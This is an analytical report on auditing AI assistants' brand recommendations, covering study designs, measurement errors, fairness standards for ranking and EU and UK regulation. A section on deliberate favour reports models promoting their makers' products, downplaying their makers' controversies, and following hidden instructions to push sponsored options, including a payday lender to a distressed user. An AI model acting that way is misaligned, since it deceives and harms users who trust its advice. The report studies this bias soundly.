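No single study design separates the effects of quality, fame and the information an assistant reads, but the designs have different weaknesses, so one can be used to check another. For example, a name-swap test can show that a brand's name helps it get recommended, and laboratory scores can then show whether the names that help most belong to better products.

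| Design | Example | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Malthouse and colleagues | Measures that rise with recommendations from those that do not | Cause from effect, or quality from fame when they rise together |
| Regression with controls | Pitenin | One factor from others that the researchers measured well | Effects of unmeasured or badly measured factors; direct effects of quality from those that pass through a factor outside the model |
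| Name swap | *Incumbent Advantage* | The effect of a name from the effect of the product description | Mere familiarity from what the model has learned about the brand's quality; it also cannot test entry |
| Search on and off | Monaco and colleagues | Answers from memory alone from answers with search available | Memory from web pages within a searched answer, or good products from well-covered ones |
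| Counting names in open training text | Mozafari and colleagues | Training exposure from current public interest, where the two differ | Frequent praise from frequent criticism, or exposure from the quality that may have caused it |
| Outside quality records | Ibrahim and Zaki | Recommendations that are better than the market average from those that are not | A model that recognises quality from one that reads the official score or follows fame that good providers have earned |

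## Errors that make an audit misread a market

Even a well-designed study can misread a market if it leaves out half the firms or miscounts their names. Both errors have happened in audits of AI recommendations, and in two cases the researchers found the error themselves and published a correction.

### The list of competitors

An auditor first needs a list of competing firms, and a list drawn from the assistant's answers leaves out every firm the assistant never names. The table compares the rules four audits used to choose which firms to include.

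| Audit | Source of the list | Size | Firms it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco and colleagues | Brands that at least one system mentioned five times | 1,176 brands | Any firm that assistants rarely or never name |
| Malthouse and colleagues | A brand survey, market-share data and trial runs of the models | 82 brands in the main regression | Smaller firms that the models did not name in the trials |
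| Jack and colleagues | Software rankings, start-up lists and company registers, with AI-written drafts to fill gaps | 533 brands | Most small firms, because the catalogue is only a sample |
| Pitenin | Google's listings for two areas, plus venues found through the answers | 4,776 venues | Businesses that Google does not list as places to eat or drink |

Monaco's rule selects brands by how often assistants mention them, which is also what the audit measures. A brand needed to appear in only about 0.3% of one system's 1,600 answers per market, but even that low threshold can distort the results. Suppose a market has 100 obscure insurers, and assistants name four of them in 1% of answers each and never name the rest. The audit keeps only those four and gives obscure insurers an average of 1%, although the average for all 100 is 0.04%. If famous insurers average 3%, they seem to get three times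 as many mentions as obscure ones, when they actually get 75 times as many. Monaco and colleagues therefore probably underestimated the advantage of much-searched brands, which they found to be modest. They repeated the analysis with a threshold of ten mentions, but raising the threshold cannot restore the excluded firms.

Malthouse's list has a subtler selection problem. Famous brands stayed on it even if the models ignored them, while some less famous brands joined it because the models had named them in trial runs. This makes fame look like a weaker predictor than it is, so the true correlation between search interest and recommendations may be higher than 0.63. The comparison with brand salience doesn't have this problem, because the survey scored only its own brands.

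Pitenin's census came closest to a complete list. Google returns at most 20 places per request, so one search of central Ubud would have missed most of its cafés. Whenever a request returned exactly 20, the team split the area into four and searched again. To estimate how many businesses were still missing, the team compared the census with Foursquare's list, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. After corrections, the census contained about 1,789 of 3,516 recent Foursquare entries, or 51%. If the 4,776 businesses in the census were also 51% of all food businesses, the total would be about 9,400. Many of the missing businesses seem to be street stalls and bars inside hotels. Including all the missing businesses would raise the share of venues that the assistants never recommended from 85.6% to more than 92%.

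The assistants' answers influenced even this list, because the team added 70 venues after looking up names the assistants had given. That lookup did not collect opening hours. As a result, venues with listed hours appeared to have about half the odds of being recommended (odds ratio 0.54). The team traced this result to the missing field and disregarded it.

A short list of brands can also make a busy market look empty. Żatuchin calls a question a "vacuum" if each of his ten brands for that industry appears in fewer than half of the answers. He found 19 vacuums among 250 questions. In 18 of them, the most-named brand was outside his sample, according to a language model that reread the answers. A retailer might have seen an opening in the question about luxury fashion, for example, even though the answers already named Net-a-Porter.

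### The wording of the questions

Questions that name brands distort measures of the whole market as well as the rates of those brands. Żatuchin's mean Gini coefficient for recommendations is 0.30 with all 250 questions and 0.33 without the 50 comparison questions. In health technology, removing them raises the coefficient from 0.33 to 0.41. The comparison questions probably made the market look more equal because he had spread the brand names across them. Six of the remaining 200 questions also name a brand from his sample.

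Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the most common answer. When Parikh asked models to name a coffee brand, the most common answer was Starbucks. When he asked for recommendations, it was Lavazza, and when he then asked for a single pick, it was Stumptown. Across 42 categories, asking for a recommendation instead of a name changed the most common brand in 16, and asking for a final pick changed it in 26.

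Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also change the answer. In Bali, two Perplexity answers overlapped by 0.40 on average when the wording was the same and by 0.19 when it differed. For Gemini, the figures were 0.45 and 0.30, while for Claude the wording made almost no difference.

Real buyers vary their wording much more than researchers do. The audience research firm SparkToro and the AI-tracking firm Gumshoe asked 142 people to write a request for headphones for a relative who travels. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the average similarity between these prompts was 0.081, on a scale where identical prompts score 1. Even so, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. An auditor can therefore vary the questions and still get a usable rate for the leading brands.

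Buyers also include more personal details in their prompts than many audits do. For *Are You Picking the Prompts for AI Tracking Without Observing Real Customers*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reviewed 387 real prompts. The average prompt contained 1.24 personal details in June 2026, up from 0.36 in July 2025. According to Seer, most tracking tools use prompts with none.

Leaving the type of buyer out of the prompts probably affects results for mid-market brands most. When Jack and colleagues changed the type of buyer, the turnover in recommendations (1 minus the overlap) was 0.20 to 0.29 for category leaders but reached 0.75 for mid-market brands. Some of this turnover is ordinary variation, since repeating the same prompt gave a turnover of 0.39 to 0.50 for whole lists.

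### Repeated answers and new questions

SparkToro and Gumshoe also measured how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. In November and December 2025, volunteers ran 12 prompts about products and services such as chef's knives and cancer hospitals. They ran each one 60 to 100 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, 2,961 runs in all. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that there were 600 volunteers. ChatGPT and Google each gave the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

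These figures are less chaotic than they sound, because an exact list can be very unlikely to repeat even when every brand's inclusion rate is stable. If ten brands each have an independent 70% chance of appearing in an answer, the probability that two answers both include or both omit a given brand is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The probability that they name exactly the same brands is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

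Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, concluded that any tool offering a "ranking position in AI" is "full of baloney". He had expected AI tracking to be pointless, but SparkToro now considers visibility useful when measured over many prompts and runs. His conclusion about rankings is too broad for some markets, since DeWalt consistently led the drill lists that Malthouse and colleagues collected.

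The number of answers determines how precisely an auditor knows a brand's rate for one question. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate this, and it works better than the usual formula in small samples. For a rate p over n answers, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Answers that name the brand | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
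| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

A brand mentioned in 6 of 10 sampled answers could appear in a third of all answers or in four-fifths of them. A brand mentioned in none of the 10 could still appear in a quarter of all answers.

These intervals apply only to the question the auditor asked. HubSpot, for example, appeared in most answers to some of Żatuchin's software questions and in no answers to others. A thousand answers to one of those questions would give a very precise figure for that question but a poor estimate for software questions in general.

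Let B be the variance of a brand's true rate from question to question, and W the average variance among answers to the same question. With m questions and r answers to each, the standard error of the brand's overall rate is:

√(B/m + W/(m × r))

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the second term. The table shows this for 100 answers and a brand with an overall rate of 40%, B = 0.16 and W = 0.08. HubSpot's rates vary slightly more between questions than this brand's do.

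| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 points |
| 10 | 10 | 13 points |
| 50 | 2 | 6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

Jack and colleagues' main tables show how an audit can overstate its precision. For GPT-5.4 mini at its lower reasoning setting, they report that category leaders were recommended 29.4% of the time once they had surfaced, with an interval of 28.9% to 29.9%. That calculation treats each answer-brand pair as independent, although all the pairs come from 215 prompts. They acknowledge that such intervals can be too narrow, and in a later comparison of models they used the better method of resampling whole prompts.

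### Matching names in the answers

The first version of Żatuchin's study searched for each brand name as a string of letters, so it counted words such as "they", "key" and "journey" as mentions of the consulting firm EY. As a result, EY seemed to appear in 95.5% of answers to an average consulting question. Correcting the error lowered the figure to 58.8% and moved EY from first to sixth among the ten firms.

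Matching errors also affected brands other than EY. After correction, Implement Consulting fell from 735 answers to 13 because the software had counted the verb "implement". The software had also mistaken part of the word "otherwise" for the payment company Wise, and "CGM", an abbreviation for glucose monitors, for CompuGroup Medical. The correction removed about a quarter of all recorded mentions.

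The mean Gini coefficient moved only from 0.28 to 0.30, so the summary figures gave little sign of a problem. The share of questions on which all three systems agreed on the top brand changed more, from 41.6% to 57.2%, partly because of the matching error. By then, Pitenin had cited the 41.6% figure to support his own finding that assistants disagree.

Żatuchin's new software looks for whole words and requires a capital letter in names such as Stripe and Notion. For the most ambiguous names, it also checks the surrounding text. Two language models classified all 300 sampled matches as correct, but Żatuchin has not yet completed his own check of a smaller sample. The software failed on 14 of 20 sentences written to trick it.

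In the Bali census, the matching errors made a Foursquare listing appear to raise a venue's chance of being recommended. Listed venues first appeared to have 1.70 times the odds of unlisted ones. With better matching, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The software had missed recommended venues more often when they were not on Foursquare, and it wrongly counted the ones it missed as never recommended.

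Suppose that 100 cafés are on Foursquare and 100 are not, and that assistants recommend 20 from each group. If the software recognises 19 of the 20 recommended cafés that are listed but only 12 of the 20 that are not, the odds ratio is (19/81) / (12/88), or 1.72, although the listing makes no difference. The software is still right about 191 of the 200 cafés, so overall accuracy can be high even when the comparison is badly wrong. An auditor therefore needs to compare error rates between the groups under study, such as famous and obscure brands.

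Strict rules can also cause undercounting. Jack and colleagues counted a brand as recommended only when two language models both labeled it that way, and the two models' lists overlapped by 0.65 to 0.67. If both lists were equally long, the rule would discard about a fifth of each. The assistants may therefore have recommended a larger share of the surfaced brands than the paper reports.

### The system behind the answers

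Most academic audits use an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, whereas most shoppers use an app or website. The auditor chooses settings that the shopper never sees. Żatuchin limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and about 10% of GPT's September answers reached the limit, so some may have been cut off mid-list. Pitenin allowed Claude two searches per answer to save money, and Claude used both in 97.6% of cases. His main conclusions held when he left Claude out.

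According to Search Engine Journal, the SparkToro study left open whether API answers vary as much as the answers people get by entering prompts by hand. Being logged in may matter less. AdLift's *LLM Brand Consistency Research* (2026) reports that logged-in and anonymous users saw the same core brands with over 90% consistency on average. But AdLift sells marketing services, and agreement on core brands could hide differences among smaller ones.

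Auditors can easily lose track of the location their questions are sent from. Żatuchin sent his February questions from a Google cloud service without recording its region, and his September questions from a home connection in northern Europe. Gemini's API had no setting for the user's location, so Pitenin put the place name in every question.

Newer models can also name more brands per answer, which raises inclusion rates even if the model's preference for each brand is unchanged. In Jack and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 mini named an average of 7.7 brands per answer, GPT-5.4 named 10.6 and GPT-5.5 named 16.4. Anthropic's models showed no such increase. Auditors comparing versions should therefore report the average number of brands per answer alongside inclusion rates.

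Individual answers can vary a great deal even when brands' average inclusion rates keep almost the same order. In Żatuchin's repeat study, the average rates for 50 brands in February and September had a rank correlation of 0.994. Each brand's average comes from about 750 answers (50 questions, three systems and five repeats), so random variation adds a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points. If the brands' true averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, two rounds should have a correlation of about 20² / (20² + 1.8²), or 0.992, even if single answers vary widely.

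He also used the same questions in both rounds, so an unrepresentative set would not have lowered the correlation. In Bali, the correlation between venues' recommendation rates two weeks apart was 0.47, but answers two weeks apart were about as similar as repeats from the original week. The low correlation therefore probably reflects the small second round, which had 144 answers, more than any real change.

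The 0.994 also describes models with the same version names in both rounds, so it doesn't measure what changed for people whose assistant moved to a new model in between. Perplexity's version name stayed the same, but its answers became a third shorter, and the brand it named most stayed the same on only 73.6% of questions, compared with 86.4% for GPT and 91.6% for Gemini.

Audits also go out of date quickly. The GPT and Gemini models that Monaco and colleagues tested in October 2026 were already behind their developers' best. Parikh spot-checked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In 25 of the 26 categories where other models named one brand first but picked a different one, Opus 5.5 also moved away from the first-named brand. That suggests some continuity between model generations, but the check covered only one model and one kind of question. None of these audits tested the flagship models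 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered in December 2026.

### Visibility vendors and a credible audit

Graphite's *Demystifying Randomness in AI* counts more than 70 tools for measuring AI visibility launched since June 2024. Their sellers benefit if firms believe that AI visibility is scarce, that it can be measured, and that marketing can improve it. Audits can support the first two beliefs, but supporting the third requires an experiment that changes something about a firm and measures the result.

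Vendors' advice often goes beyond their evidence. AdLift compared platforms and login states, yet it advises brands missing from AI answers to get more citations on authoritative websites. Jack and colleagues, who work for a firm that advises on AI marketing, recommend different investments for each tier of brand but acknowledge that they did not run the experiment needed to test this advice. Żatuchin, who also works for a visibility firm, is more careful and writes that his audit supports no claim about the return on such spending.

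A commercial interest does not make a result wrong. Readers can check a study like the Bali census, with its published plan and corrections, much more easily than a vendor's score with no published questions or answers. A credible audit of cordless drills, for example, would meet these conditions:

1. The auditor lists the competing brands from retailers' catalogues and sales data before asking any questions, and separately records any other brands that appear in the answers.
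2. About 100 questions, based on real buyers' requests, contain no brand names. Some include a budget, a task or a level of skill.
3. Each system answers every question at least three times, over several days. With the variances in the example above, this gives a 95% margin of about 8.5 points either side of a brand's rate. The auditor calculates intervals by resampling whole questions.
4. The auditor fixes the name-matching rules before seeing any results. A person then checks a few hundred matches and some complete answers, and compares the error rates for famous and obscure brands.
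5. The report gives the exact model, dates, country, language and search settings, and repeats a sample of the questions in the consumer app.
6. The auditor publishes the analysis plan in advance, and later the questions, raw answers, code, corrections and sources of funding.

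## What would count as unfair treatment of a competing firm

A good audit can show that assistants recommend one drill maker in 70% of their answers and a rival in 5%. Whether that is unfair depends on what an assistant owes the firms it chooses between. Some people want product pages with the same content to get the same rank. Others want exposure to follow merit or market share, or want the assistant to consider every suitable firm. Others think the assistant owes firms nothing and should give the buyer the best advice.

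### One market under several standards

Suppose three firms make all the drills sold in a country, and an assistant recommends one firm per answer.

| Firm | Share of sales | Average rating | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4.4 | 70% |
| B | 30% | 4.5 | 25% |
| C | 10% | 4.6 | 5% |

The next table gives the share of recommendations that each firm would receive under four standards.

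| Standard | A | B | C | A's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to sales | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10 points |
| Equal exposure | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.7 points |
| In proportion to rating | 32.6% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 37.4 points |
| Highest rating always wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70 points |

A's lead looks modest by the first standard and indefensible by the last. C gets too little under all four standards, with a shortfall of between 5 and 95 points. There is no figure for equal rank for equal content, because nobody has shown the assistant C's drill under A's name.

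### Equal rank for equal content

Monaco and colleagues based their name-swap experiment on the standard of "equal rank at equal content". By this standard, C is treated unfairly if its product page ranks lower than the same page would with A's name on it. Nobody has to agree on what makes a good drill, because only the name changes. The standard also matches the idea of discrimination used in the hiring studies that inspired name-swap tests.

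However, an assistant could pass this test and still rarely recommend C, because its search never finds C's page. It could also ignore names but favour drills with many reviews, which A has collected over decades. To pass, the assistant would also have to disregard information that a name sometimes carries and the page lacks, such as a long record of honouring warranties.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

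Much of the research on fair ranking starts from a rule that *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) adapts from earlier work by Singh and Joachims, in which each item gets exposure in proportion to its merit. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) writes it as an equation that must hold for every pair of items i and j:

exposure(i) / merit(i) = exposure(j) / merit(j)

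An item's exposure is the attention it gets from its position, averaged over all the rankings the system might produce. Merit usually means relevance to the request.

The best argument for the rule is that small differences in merit can otherwise produce large differences in attention. Suppose the top place in a list of two gets twice the attention of the other. If the assistant always puts C (4.6 stars) above B (4.5), C gets twice B's attention for a rating 2% higher. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) makes the general point that the ranking most useful to users can be unfair to the items in it, even if the system knows every item's usefulness perfectly. To satisfy the rule, the assistant would have to put C first in about 52% of answers and B first in the rest. Assistants already vary their answers, so they could satisfy it over many answers, though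 not within a single one.

A weaker rule would require only that better items get more exposure than worse ones. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) warns that under this rule, exposure can make an item more popular, which then gets it even more exposure, in a runaway loop. The paper's standard therefore also requires that items of similar relevance get similar exposure.

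Merit has no agreed unit. Allocating exposure in proportion to ratings treats a 4.6-star drill as about 5% better than a 4.4-star one. If buyers consider 4.0 stars the minimum and only the rating above that counts as merit, the fair shares become 27%, 33% and 40%, and A's surplus grows from 37 percentage points to 43. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, notes that some definitions of fairness leave merit out, and that what merit means depends on one's view of equal opportunity.

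Some measures of this kind would also miss the problem in the example. The one in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* penalises a ranking only when the item with more merit gets more than its share, on the assumption that optimising for usefulness will prevent the opposite. If merit is measured by ratings, this measure would not penalise A's 70%, because A has the lowest rating.

Exposure can also be worth more to one firm than to another. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that exposure in proportion to merit can leave an item far worse off than it would be with another item's exposure. The paper calls this envy. Suppose 100 builders and 100 people who rarely drill ask for advice. If all of them were recommended Fennick, 80 of the builders and 20 of the others would buy it. If they were all recommended Ardmoor, 50 and 10 would. Fennick's merit is then 100 and Ardmoor's is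 60, so exposure in proportion to merit gives Fennick 125 of the 200 answers and Ardmoor 75.

To maximize total sales, the assistant gives all 75 of Ardmoor's answers to people who rarely drill. Fennick sells 85 drills and Ardmoor sells seven or eight, though Ardmoor would have sold about 52 with Fennick's answers. The assistant followed the rule exactly, but Ardmoor got 60% as much exposure as Fennick and only 9% as many sales.

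Proportional exposure does not guarantee that a firm stays in business, either. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) studies platforms that match two groups of users. It describes an algorithm that tracks each candidate's exposure per unit of merit and raises the rank of those who have fallen behind. But the paper argues that this kind of fairness keeps users on a platform only when the exposure it gives them happens to match what they need to stay.

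### Market share, equal consideration and the buyer's interest

Market share is easier to measure than merit, and it reflects what many people chose to buy. An assistant whose recommendations matched market share would not favour or disadvantage any firm relative to the existing market. But sales also reflect shelf space and bulk contracts, and by this standard a firm founded last month would deserve no recommendations.

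The standard also becomes circular as more people buy what an assistant recommends. If a fifth of buyers followed the recommendations in the example and the rest bought as before, A's share of sales would rise to 62% and C's would fall to 9%. An auditor using the new sales figures would find that A's surplus had shrunk from 10 points to 8, even though the assistant's recommendations had not changed.

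To give firms an equal chance of being considered, the assistant would have to look at A, B and C before choosing, without guaranteeing any of them a place. Most small firms drop out at this stage, so considering them all would let a new firm win on the merits of its product. This is easy with three drill makers but hard with the 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in the Bali census. Someone also has to decide which firms are eligible and stop one seller from registering fifty shops to get fifty chances.

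Equal exposure is a much stricter requirement. Its simplest measure in the survey is the difference between two candidates' exposure, which is 65 points for A and C. If an assistant named five Balinese venues per answer, equal exposure would mean that each venue appeared in about one of every 955 answers, and a couple planning a romantic dinner would in effect receive five random names.

An assistant might instead serve only the buyer. The buyer asked for the advice, and an independent financial adviser likewise owes loyalty to the client, not to the funds the client might buy. If ratings measured quality perfectly and every buyer wanted the same thing, the assistant should recommend C every time. But the 0.2-star difference between A and C may be noise, and if A and B went out of business, C could raise its prices. The standard is also hard to enforce, because without a good measure of quality,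 a provider can defend almost any list as the best advice.

Rules about how an assistant chooses, such as applying the same criteria to every firm, are easier to defend than targets for how often it recommends each firm. Setting those targets requires agreeing on a figure for what each firm deserves, and the example shows that reasonable figures can differ widely.

### Whether a known name deserves an advantage

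Buyers cannot judge some products before using them, so they rely on reputation. *Incumbent Advantage* studied skincare for that reason. Monaco and colleagues add that favouring well-known brands may match what the average consumer expects.

Some arithmetic shows why this can be sensible. Suppose the average drill brand has 4.2 stars, and a careful adviser gives that average the weight of 50 reviews when judging any particular brand. A has 5,000 reviews with an average of 4.4, while C has 10 with an average of 4.6. The adviser's estimates are:

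- A: (50 × 4.2 + 5,000 × 4.4) / 5,050 = 4.40
- C: (50 × 4.2 + 10 × 4.6) / 60 = 4.27

The adviser should recommend A even though C has the higher rating, because ten reviews are too few to outweigh what is normal for the market.

But if assistants always recommend A, C may never get the 50 or so reviews it would need, at its current average, to catch up. Recommending C in one answer out of twenty would give those buyers a drill that the adviser estimates is 0.13 stars worse, but it would show whether C's drill is really better. This supports giving lesser-known firms occasional chances rather than equal exposure.

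The defence also depends on how much the name adds to the other evidence. It is weak when the buyer can check the product's specifications, as with a charging cable. It fails when a firm is well known for reasons that reflect badly on it, as some of the investment advisers with disciplinary records may have been.

### Inherited prominence and deliberate favour

A might lead because of training text that nobody chose for A's benefit, or because the assistant's developer owns A or is paid by it. A could get 70% of the recommendations in either case, but only the second would be a deliberate favour.

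The obvious place to look for unfair treatment is in how AI models rank their own companies' products. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, and compared the answers with the products' benchmark scores. Models from all three companies ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency to do so.

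A gap of 0.2 positions is small, equivalent to moving up one place in one answer out of five. Benchmarks leave out things that matter to buyers, such as price and ease of use, and these could justify part of the gap. The audit shows a pattern of self-promotion but does not show that anyone intended it.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a pre-registered study, tested for a related tendency by showing models critical material about a company and asking whether to change dealings with the company. One example was a blog post by a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies more than other companies'. The study found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google, so developers can apparently avoid the problem.

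Changing the identity a model is given separates self-favour from fame more directly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models that they were ChatGPT or Gemini, then asked them to evaluate job candidates and software associated with each. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher marks to those that matched their assigned identity. Each model's training text was the same under both identities, so the products' fame cannot explain the change. This does not show that a developer planned the favouritism, because a model that has learned to speak well of itself may do the same for its maker's products.

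A company that deploys a model can deliberately make it favour some firms' products over others, using instructions that the user never sees. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), researchers nudged models to promote sponsored options. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both recommended a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials. When the user only wanted help with a maths problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo advertised a study tool in 58% of trials and GPT-4o in 4%. According to the paper's title, a thirty-token request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The two OpenAI models are old, but the experiment shows how easily a company can sell the recommendations of a model it deploys.

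OpenAI says that advertisements in ChatGPT do not influence its answers, and that it labels them and keeps them separate. That promise concerns the text of the answer, but an advertisement beside it can still win customers from a firm that the answer recommends. Outsiders can't inspect the system to check the promise, but they could compare how often answers include a brand before and after it starts advertising. OpenAI could provide better evidence by pausing advertisements for a random half of its advertisers and publishing the effect on how often answers include them.

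The table shows how some kinds of evidence could distinguish the two causes.

| Evidence | Inherited prominence | Favour for an owner or advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions put to other companies' models | They favour the brand about as much | The preference is strongest in one company's systems |
| The same model under another company's identity | The preference stays the same | A preference for its maker's products weakens or switches |
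| The start or end of a commercial deal, with no change of model | Nothing changes at that date | The brand's inclusion rate rises or falls |
| Hidden instructions, tuning examples and ranking weights | They give the brand no special treatment | They favour the brand |

Parikh made the first comparison with a panel of 102 models. Anthropic's models favoured Claude much more than the others did, and fame alone does not explain the difference. But only the last kind of evidence can show what a company intended, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

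### The ranking rule in the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large technology companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from favouring its own products and services over similar offers from other firms when it crawls, indexes and ranks. Its ranking conditions must also be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

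The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, names seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, so the rule did not bind ChatGPT or Claude at that time. The Commission saw no need to amend the DMA, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that large technology companies were giving the Commission figures in June on how many people use their assistants.

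*Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, explains why the outcome is uncertain. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. The drafters had products such as Alexa and Siri in mind. A chatbot that completes a purchase at a shop seems to fit the definition better than one that only lists drills.

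The Commission has enforced the rule against Google Search. In July 2026 it fined Google €460 million for giving its own services, including shopping, hotels, transport and sports results, more prominence than similar services from other companies. Google had 60 days to comply and could appeal, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The finding does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and to AI Mode, and the Commission said talks on this would continue.

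According to Rijo, the Commission's test for unfair treatment has three parts, and all three have to be met: Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and displays it in or beside the results, other firms offer similar services that Google also ranks there, and Google treats its own service more favourably. A service can count as distinct if it draws on a pre-selected pool of sources instead of the whole web. Rijo argues that this reasoning could extend to any display built mainly on licensed feeds, which might include AI shopping results.

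The test compares Google's services with other firms' services, so a gap between two independent drill makers would not meet it. C might have a case if A belonged to Google. The separate duty to apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions may cover more cases. The April review lists an investigation opened in November 2025 into whether Google demotes media publishers' content in its search results. That case concerns how Google treats outside firms, so it is more relevant to C than the July decision.

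ChatGPT does fall under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. In August 2026, the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, provide access to data and publish transparency reports, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. None of these duties bans favouring one firm over another, though access to data could help researchers detect it. The designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. It may therefore not cover a recommendation from the model's memory.

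### Britain's fair-ranking requirement

A rule from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) deals more directly with the treatment of outside firms. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, requires Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has another commercial arrangement with it or has kept its content out of Google's AI features. It must also judge its own products and services by the same criteria as equivalent ones from other firms. "Publisher" means anyone who makes content available on the web, including a drill maker with a website. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

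The requirement covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant or any other company's chatbot. When the CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, it left Gemini out because the proportion of people using the assistant "in a way akin to general search" was "very low", according to Press Gazette's *Google search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. The CMA said it would keep that decision under review. OpenAttribution objected in the CMA's consultation that AI Mode already resembles Gemini more than it resembles a page of search results, and that Google could escape the rule by moving features from AI Mode to Gemini.

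Even within AI Mode, it is unclear how far the rule reaches. It applies to "organic search results", meaning unpaid ones, which clearly include a link to C's website but may not include an unlinked mention of C in a sentence the model wrote.

A gap in visibility would not by itself breach the requirement, which governs Google's criteria and not the resulting shares. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give relevance, quality and the user's context as examples of acceptable criteria. If these criteria put A in 70% of the answers, A's lead would be lawful, but the same share would be a breach if Google had taken A's advertising into account.

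The retailer Lovehoney asked the CMA to state explicitly that Google must apply the same criteria to different outside businesses. The CMA replied in its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), that the existing wording already covers this. It also declined to define "objective", although Skyscanner, Trainline and others had asked for a clearer definition based on standards outsiders could verify. A dispute about whether fame is an objective criterion would therefore depend on the ordinary meaning of the word.

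A single firm has limited ways to complain. Google must let publishers report harm to a market from a significant ranking change, but this route excludes complaints solely about one publisher's position relative to another's. Google must pass the feedback to the CMA if at least 50 publishers respond within 30 business days of the change. C could still write directly to the CMA, which has invited comments on Google's changes.

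### Complaints from firms

Most of the public complaints so far concern Google's search results. The European Publishers Council's *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026) argues that Google's ranking systematically disadvantages news publishers. A coalition of rail, airline and hospitality companies also welcomed the Commission's decision, but their joint statement, the CER's *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), says that how compliance will work in practice is still unresolved. Both groups want better treatment for their own services and websites.

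Disputes about AI assistants have mostly concerned access to customers. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) lists Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent, an Italian case about Meta installing its assistant in WhatsApp, and Elon Musk's threat to sue Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. Musk's complaint is about how a store ranks apps rather than what an assistant recommends.

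No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a complaint by a manufacturer whose products an assistant didn't recommend. To show unfair treatment, the manufacturer would need more than a low inclusion rate. Under the British rule, for example, it would need evidence that Google used a forbidden criterion, such as a rival's rank rising when the rival began to advertise and falling when the rival stopped.
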